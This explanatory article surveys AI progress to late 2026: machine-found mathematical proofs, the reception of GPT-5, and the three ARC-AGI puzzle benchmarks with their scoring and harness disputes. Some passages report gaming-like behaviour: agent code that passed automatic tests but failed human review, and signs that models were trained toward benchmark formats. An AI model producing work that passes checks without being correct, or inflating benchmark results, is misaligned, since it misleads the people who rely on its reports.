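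OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Davis and Marcus wanted a model that gives up when it should, and a list of successes can't show whether this one does, because it omits any confident false proofs of the other problems. The prompt also discouraged giving up. Zvi quotes an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was "open".

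### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The theorem states that the Riemann zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. It implies that the number of primes below any x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of OpenAI's October results had ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to about x to the power 7/8. For x = 10²⁴, the full theorem lowers the limit from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

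The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it the next day, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. In the announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing the general approach and then falling far behind Claude near the end. Because the work was a collaboration, it gives less evidence about AI working alone than the October results do.

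Few people expected a solution so soon. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao thought one was unlikely before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and a week before the announcement forecasters still predicted one in 2035. Those forecasts were much further off than anything critics had written in March 2025.

On 4 December OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and published six papers with the proof. The conjecture states that any smooth four-dimensional space with the basic shape of a sphere can be smoothly turned into the ordinary sphere. The model's proposed counterexamples are exotic spheres, which can be stretched into the ordinary sphere only with creases or corners. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional case remained open, as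 MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. This proof takes a different route from the main paper and does not cover additional claims, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*.

### Why checkable work moves faster

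A reliable checker helps a model twice, first in training and then in use. In training, a careless grader rewards convincing errors, and the model learns to write them. Suppose a model proves 5% of its training problems, and the grader accepts every correct proof along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of rewarded proofs that are correct is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95f).

If f is 20%, only about 21% of the rewarded proofs are correct. With Lean, f is practically zero as long as the formal statement matches the problem, and nobody has to read the attempts.

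A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if a checker can pick out its correct answers. A model that finds a proof in 1% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts, and Lean, a proof checker, can reject the failed ones. Someone who asks for a business plan can't filter out 499 bad ones as easily. Models still do poorly on much of the work that is hard to grade.

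Even in science, checking an idea can take a very long time. Patel gives an example from astronomy in *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026. Copernicus's model, in which the planets circle the Sun, was closer to the truth than Ptolemy's but at first made worse predictions. A training process that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's model.

But written proofs were also hard to grade in March 2025, and developers got past that within months. If OpenAI's methods for hard-to-check tasks are as general as its team says, the advantage of mathematics may last only a few years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves both possibilities open, including one in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

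### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been cautious on this question. Years earlier he had asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win IMO gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and in June 2026 Patel admitted in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson had been right. In February that year, Patel had pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on whether the need for checkable tasks meant that models were not really general. Amodei answered that they generalise well beyond such tasks, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026).

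Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

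A major reason was mathematics, where models had gone from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that models are best at, in that persistence can turn up many easy gains that people have missed. On this view, skill in mathematics only has to carry over to AI research, and better AI would then handle other tasks, such as planning weddings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, drew a similar conclusion from the Riemann proof. He expects the same methods to work on anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI.

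Others who looked at the same year did not shorten their forecasts as much. Noahpinion summarises the technologist Ramez Naam's argument from September that AI could still automate only short pieces of AI research and that each further gain would need much more computing and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the last, and estimated that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

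These objections point to a problem with Patel's comparison. Checking a proof in Lean takes little compute, so a model can fail hundreds of times for each success. But testing an idea for training a frontier model may require an expensive training run, and no company can afford 500 of those to find one idea that works. Patel's argument is stronger for ideas that researchers can first test on small models, provided the gains persist in larger ones.

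## The release of GPT-5 and the verdict of a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than three weeks after announcing that one of its models had achieved a gold-medal score in the mathematics olympiad. Within a week, several well-known commentators suggested that AI progress had stalled. The public could not use the olympiad model, so people judged progress by what they could try in ChatGPT.

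### What OpenAI had led people to expect

Many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024, about a year after GPT-4, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a launch-day article. Altman kept raising expectations during the wait, as Marcus recounts in *GPT-5*, his review published two days after the launch. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Just before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*. On the livestream he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o to a college student, then called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything".

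### What went wrong

Some charts on the livestream had bars that did not match their numbers. One made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. Another showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to ‘Chart-Crime moment’ during GPT-5 launch* gives the correct figures: 74.9% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 52.8% without it, 69.1% for o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o.

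*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 the only model in ChatGPT without warning. The router that chose between its versions was also broken at launch, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). For a programmer who was used to o3 and now got GPT-5 without reasoning, the new product really was worse, because it solved 53% of such tasks while o3 had solved 69%.

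Other users missed GPT-4o's warmer personality. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who felt bereft when their preferred model disappeared. According to VentureBeat, thousands signed a petition, and OpenAI agreed the day after the launch to bring GPT-4o back. Altman later told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025). Much of the anger was therefore about a product decision and had little to do with the model's abilities.

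Failure examples also spread within hours. Besides the miscounted b's in "blueberry", they included a map of the United States, described in *GPT-5 failed the hype test*, with states called "New Jefst" and "Krizona". Some defenders replied that ChatGPT still used an older model to draw images. Marcus answered that this was a poor excuse for a system OpenAI had promoted as nearly AGI. His answer is fair as a criticism of the product, but if the defenders were right, the map is weak evidence about the new model's reasoning.

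### How the verdict formed

On the prediction market Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. That bet compared OpenAI with its rivals, so the drop doesn't show that traders thought the whole field had slowed. Wilkins soon made that broader claim in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, writing that progress was "slowing down to a crawl", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

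Some of that coverage left out contrary evidence. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a rebuttal from the same month, the *Financial Times* quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, on the growing focus on applications but omitted his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper updated the article after he complained. Two days after the launch, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

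Marcus's own review is more measured than its subtitle, "Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In about an hour of use, GPT-5 answered several of his first questions correctly and failed badly only with images. His main complaint was that GPT-5 was not a radical advance, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been. He considered it barely better than xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, and noted that it did worse than Grok 4 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 also made familiar kinds of mistakes, such as breaking the rules of chess.

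Marcus blamed poor generalisation beyond the training data, the same weakness he had seen in Apple's puzzle results. He cited a new study from Arizona State University, which called step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside that data. He concluded that scaling alone would not lead to AGI.

He defined hitting a wall as making real progress on some dimensions and none on others. By that definition, a field can hit a wall while its overall capability rises quickly, so the claim is much weaker than most readers of the headlines would have understood. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling alone, because it depended heavily on reasoning training.

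The computer scientist Cal Newport gave a fuller explanation in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, published in *The New Yorker* on 12 August. The article begins with a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers found that language models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and computing power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and the company eventually released it as GPT-4.5. Newport told NPR, in an interview carried by NSPR (2025), that progress "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter".

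In Newport's account, companies then turned to post-training, the narrower training that follows the first stage. He compared this to tuning a Camry, which can make the car more useful but will never turn it into a Ferrari. He accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but thought such gains were narrow. He wrote that if the sceptics were right, AI would improve gradually over the next few years. Programming and academia would change dramatically, but most of the job market might not.

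Newport was right that OpenAI had changed its methods, but that doesn't imply smaller gains. His description of the 2020 result as an aggressive upward curve is also misleading. The researchers found that each tenfold increase in computing lowers a model's prediction error by roughly the same percentage. Each further gain was always going to cost more, so rising costs alone don't show that the relationship no longer holds.

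### What the measurements showed

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The estimates available in August 2025 were about 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The second factor is smaller, but OpenAI also took less time to achieve it. A 36-fold rise in 34 months is about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. A 25-fold rise in 29 months is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months, so the rate was about the same, if anything slightly faster. After METR (2026) added more tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes and its estimate for GPT-4 fell to 3.5 minutes, which makes the jump about 61-fold. Such large revisions mean that neither factor is precise, but the figures don't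 suggest a plateau.

Epoch AI also compared scores on benchmarks widely cited in each period and found dramatic gains both times. This is weaker evidence because Epoch AI deliberately looked for tests on which the older model had struggled. It also had to use different tests for the two jumps, since most of those from GPT-3's time were saturated.

Saturation also undermines the figures that a *New Scientist* reporter gave Obsolete as evidence of a slowdown. On MMLU, the collection of exam questions, scores rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few of the 14 points that remained. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-4 cut GPT-3's failure rate by 67% and GPT-5 cut GPT-4's by 80%, although the second gain was smaller in percentage points.

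### Why steady gains looked like a stall

If capability rises at a constant rate, the jump people see at a release depends on how long it has been since the last one. OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The table gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from results on many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the model above |
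|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 saw a gain of 23.8 points, while someone who already used o3 saw 2.9, about an eighth as much. The biggest single gain came with o1, whose name did not suggest a successor to GPT-4. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have called o3, first announced in December 2024, GPT-5, and that it would probably have seemed worthy of the name.

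GPT-5's gain of 2.9 points over o3 in less than four months is below the 4.3 expected at the recent pace of 14 points a year. But Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, so the true gain could be from 1.5 to 4.7 points. The period between the two releases is too short to distinguish a slowdown from noise. GPT-5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's longer-run trend line, which passes through 150.1 on the model's release date. However, GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line.

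Orion's failure is less clear-cut on the same scores. GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025, 11 points above GPT-4 and the best result of any model without reasoning training. It seemed disappointing partly because o3-mini, a reasoning model, had scored 141.5 a month earlier.

Competition also made GPT-5's improvement look smaller. Reviewers compared it with rival models from the previous few months, whereas GPT-4 had arrived when OpenAI had hardly any competitors. ChatGPT had launched in late 2022 on technology nearly a year old, and GPT-4 followed within four months. Obsolete suggests that two such shocks in quick succession gave the public an unrealistic idea of a normal release.

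### Where the critics were right

GPT-5 was not the expert on every subject that OpenAI had promised, so the company had little reason to complain when people circulated the model's mistakes. GPT-5 also had no clear lead over competing models. Peter Wildeford noted in his review, *GPT-5*, that the model roughly tied with Google's and xAI's models on hard science questions and failed to beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, though he found its progress in advanced mathematics in line with the trend.

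Ordinary users also gained less than the scores implied. Newport describes a YouTube reviewer who got a better chess game with Pokémon pieces and a better video script from GPT-5, but a better thumbnail and birthday invitation from GPT-4o. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones. Axios noted that GPT-5's greatest strength was coding, which produces few viral examples.

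METR's own research supports this criticism. In a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also gave an AI agent some of the same tasks, and its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) presents these results alongside data suggesting that the time horizon had recently begun to grow faster. These findings are compatible because the trial measured how useful the tools were at one moment, not how fast they were improving.

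### From "slop" to "alien tools"

The pessimism lasted through the autumn. In September *The New York Times* published an essay by Marcus (2025), *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*. In October Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. During 2025, the forecast date for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

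Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, set out the reasons in January 2026. Many in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would also improve models at tasks whose results are harder to check, such as booking a flight, but it mostly had not. Wiblin also estimated that more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from giving them longer to think, and companies could not keep increasing that time at the same rate. Some agents seemed to cost about as much per hour as a human engineer.

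By then the mood had already reversed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and over the following weeks programmers found they could leave it to work on substantial projects on its own. In December Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool.

Many people concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled and from Opus 4.5 that it was very fast, although the two models had practically the same ECI score (149.97 for Opus 4.5). Opus 4.5 was better at long software tasks, with an original METR estimate of 289 minutes compared with 138 for GPT-5, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also reached many programmers through Claude Code, a harness built for programming.

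Wiblin suggested that agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness. This could happen without any sudden advance, since a programmer could ignore a steadily improving agent for years and then adopt it within months, once it started to save time. Suppose a task takes a programmer four hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes one. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the task. With a success rate of s, delegating takes 1 + 4(1 − s) hours on average, so it saves time only when s is above 25%. At 20%, the agent wastes an average of 12 minutes per task, and at 60% it saves 84.

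### Wiblin's correction and later launches

In July 2026, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that his January piece might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". It had explained why people expected slower progress, and it came out just as agents were becoming useful. But he had also written in January that AI had not hit a wall, and had called the idea that GPT-5 showed progress had more or less stopped "clearly completely misguided".

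He also withdrew much of his argument about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that successful AI work on METR's tasks cost only about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. Wiblin brought his AGI forecast forward by about a year. He pointed out that useful agents had arrived without visible progress on abilities sceptics had called essential, such as continual learning (learning on the job, as a new employee does). But models remained bad at messy work such as running a café, so he still thought AGI might not arrive until the mid-2030s.

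The forecasts that Newport collected have proved too pessimistic. Marcus had predicted a market of $50 billion, or perhaps $100 billion, for generative AI. By Wiblin's figures, Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026. A year after GPT-5's release, the highest ECI score was 162.5, up 12.5 points. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it had risen by an average of about 10 points a year.

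Some later launches were received differently. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and its capabilities alarmed people. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it represented about six months of progress in three months. Newport remained sceptical of the company's claims. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) praised his June essay on Anthropic's report about AI building itself.

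Wiblin thinks Mythos jumped ahead because Anthropic had trained a much larger model from scratch, rumoured to be five times the size of its predecessor. If he is right, larger models still bring large gains, contrary to Newport's central claim, but the evidence is a single jump and a rumour about the model's size. Two months later Anthropic released an improved version, and progress on the internal index had returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin expects the same pattern every year or two, when companies can afford to train a model larger than any before it.

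## Three versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, on which GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4, belongs to a series of visual puzzle tests that people can solve without training. The series has had three versions, released in 2019, March 2025 and March 2026. Language models scored close to zero on each version at first and later did very well.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the original version alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at one particular task is weaker evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can train a system to any level of skill at that task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, extends this idea by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

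### What each version asks

A task in ARC-AGI-1 typically shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, as the technology company Cognizant explains in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Suppose every input shows several shapes and every output shows only the largest one. If the new input has a small red square, a blue bar and a large green cross, the right answer is a grid with only the green cross. Each task has a different rule, so remembering old answers does not help. The rules rely on ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and basic geometry.

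ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines several ideas in one task. A solver might have to keep the largest shape, turn it, and recolour it according to a symbol elsewhere in the grid. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and each turn can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. Most games take people a few minutes.

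### From near zero to saturation

Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 0 for GPT-3, near 0 for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-4o. An ordinary program had done better in 2020 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and then 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

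The same models' scores dropped to near zero on ARC-AGI-2. According to The Decoder, GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 scored 1–2%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition reached 24% at $0.20 per task. The figures for Claude Opus 5 below come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | |
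| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% | |
| 2025 | o3 | | 1% to 2% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

The competition entries had tight limits on computing and ran on a different hidden set of puzzles from the commercial models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The overall change is far too large for these differences to matter. ARC-AGI-1 remained unsolved for about five years before o3, while scores on ARC-AGI-2 reached 90% within 16 months of its release.

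The foundation attributes the change to reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Chollet was therefore right that making the older kind of model bigger would not be enough. But the low scores did not reflect a limit on language models in general, because developers kept the language model and trained it to reason.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

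When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the environments. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's creators took the gap as a sign of how far AI still was from human adaptability.

The two percentages measure different things. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation kept only environments that at least two of them finished. The human figure of 100% therefore means that some people could solve every environment, not that a typical person could. The models' figures are scores for efficiency. For each level that a model finishes, its score is

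(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the upper median, such as the third-best of five. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, later levels count for more, and a cap stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result.

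The foundation squared the ratio because it thought half marks were too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as a person. To save money, it also stops a model that has used five times as many actions as a person on a level. In an official run, the model in the last example would be stopped at 50 actions and score zero.

With that cutoff, a model that finished every level at the last permitted moment would still score about 4%. The March scores below 1% therefore mean that the models failed to finish most levels, not just that they were slow.

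Higher scores are more ambiguous. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, which Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took to mean that it solved fewer than one in ten games. But it could have got the same score by finishing every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline. Alberto also wrote that humans reliably score over 90%, but OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The gap between models and ordinary people was large, but much smaller than comparing 7.8% with 100% suggests.

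Alberto was right that the result also showed rapid progress. It was very low for a person, but it was 18 times the 0.43% scored by GPT-5.5, which had been released three months earlier. He added that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued.

On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it solved five public environments that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated some of the games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which the foundation's researchers had not seen a model do.

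### What a model may remember between moves

The foundation had decided at the launch not to use any special harness for its official scores, reasoning that a general intelligence should not need help designed for a particular task. It gave each model no tools and the same short prompt, which stated that the model was playing a game and should win.

An experiment with Opus 4.6 supported this policy. In a variant of one environment, the model scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while looking at a few of the public games. In another environment, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness contained a strategy that suited some games and was useless in others, so the model's score with it partly measured the researchers' ingenuity. The experiment also showed that the input format did not prevent the model from playing.

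On 29 July, OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

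OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products. Sol kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summarised the record when it became too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

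Squaring exaggerates the improvement in play. If Sol had finished the same levels in both tests, using about 41% fewer actions would have tripled its score. But some of the gain came from finishing more levels, as in the six-level game.

Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reads this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the organisers clearly report the settings and the cost.

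That article's headline comparison, 38.3% for Sol against 30.2% for Opus 5, is unsound because the scores come from different sets of games. OpenAI used the public games, while the official 30.2% comes from the semi-private set. This is a harder group of 55 environments that the foundation keeps hidden but runs through the companies' servers. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, 38.3% would correspond to roughly 22%, below Opus 5. The conversion is crude, but the difference between the sets is clearly big enough to reverse the ranking.

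The foundation then began to report results from two harnesses. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

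| Model | Score | Environments | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | semi-private | official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | public | official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | public | OpenAI's, reasoning kept |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | semi-private | official |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | semi-private | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | semi-private | Provider Adapter, reasoning kept |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) criticised news reports, including one from her own outlet, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. She also noted that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

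Her headline is overstated. With similar settings, Sol had scored only 38.3%, even on easier games, so the harness can't account for most of Astra's 99.9%. Under the official conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Both comparisons show a large improvement in the model, and the harness raised the score much further.

Astra's scores at different effort settings suggest why memory mattered so much. In the Standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum, presumably because it had to reconstruct more of the game each turn and extra thinking helped. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium and 98.6% at maximum. Higher effort in the Standard harness also cost less, because Astra needed fewer actions to finish.

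The right score depends on the comparison. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. It contains no hints about the games, and memory of one's own reasoning is hardly task-specific help. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same, although it still favors models that write good notes.

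Some evidence suggests that Opus 5 was also more capable than its official score showed. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own general-purpose harness. The foundation does not normally verify such results, and it does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, so this figure is weaker evidence than Astra's.

### Evidence of targeted training

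A model can still practise the format of a test when a hidden test set keeps it from memorising the answers. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions with a program, and then train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of such puzzles, a model will find the hidden ones less unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not the developers intended it.

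Its evidence is a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the test's own colour code. This is strong evidence that ARC-AGI puzzles were in the training data. It doesn't show how much they raised the score, since the code is widely available on the web and a model could learn it without special practice. OpenAI had openly trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which were intended for that purpose.

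Cognizant's experiment gives a better idea of how far practice alone can go. Its researchers trained a tiny model of 75 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of GPT-3, only on ARC puzzles. After a little over four hours of training and testing on one chip, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, close to o3's first score on a different set of tasks. The model can do nothing else, so nobody would call it generally intelligent. It solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, so the harder version better separated practice from general ability, at least for models of that size.

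For ARC-AGI-3, the dispute is mostly about Opus 5. Anthropic developed it after the format became public and has not explained the jump in its score. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 was well ahead of Fable-class models on ARC-AGI-3, but its score of 43.4 on Witness was statistically tied with those of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

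Results on two games are consistent with targeted training. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought one would expect this pattern from training on a particular genre of games, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, answered that one bad result could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt's point is fair, and Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Together, the evidence suggests that Opus 5 got somewhat better at unfamiliar games and much better at games resembling ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects models to gain broader ability as researchers add stranger cases, which he thinks happened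 with coding benchmarks.

### The results of December 2026

On 4 December the foundation announced the results of its 2026 competitions, in which teams submit their own systems, which run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the long-standing threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing with the Austrian initiative Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

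Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Chen came second, 1.40 points behind, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The $700,000 grand prize for that version remains unclaimed. Since these teams built their systems specifically for the puzzles, their scores are better evidence of how cheaply someone can now solve ARC-AGI than of general intelligence.

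Among commercial models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, 81.2%. Alberto's extended line was therefore about right for models that keep their reasoning, while Standard scores can still rise.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

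### When does a new test move the goalposts?

A defender of AI could complain that the foundation replaces each test once models pass it, first switching from grid puzzles to games and now from games to invention. The 2025 competition even moved to ARC-AGI-2 before any team had won the grand prize on ARC-AGI-1.

The foundation accepts part of this description. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". Replacing a saturated test is normal practice in measurement, and the foundation keeps the old scores on its leaderboard, so readers can still see what models have achieved.

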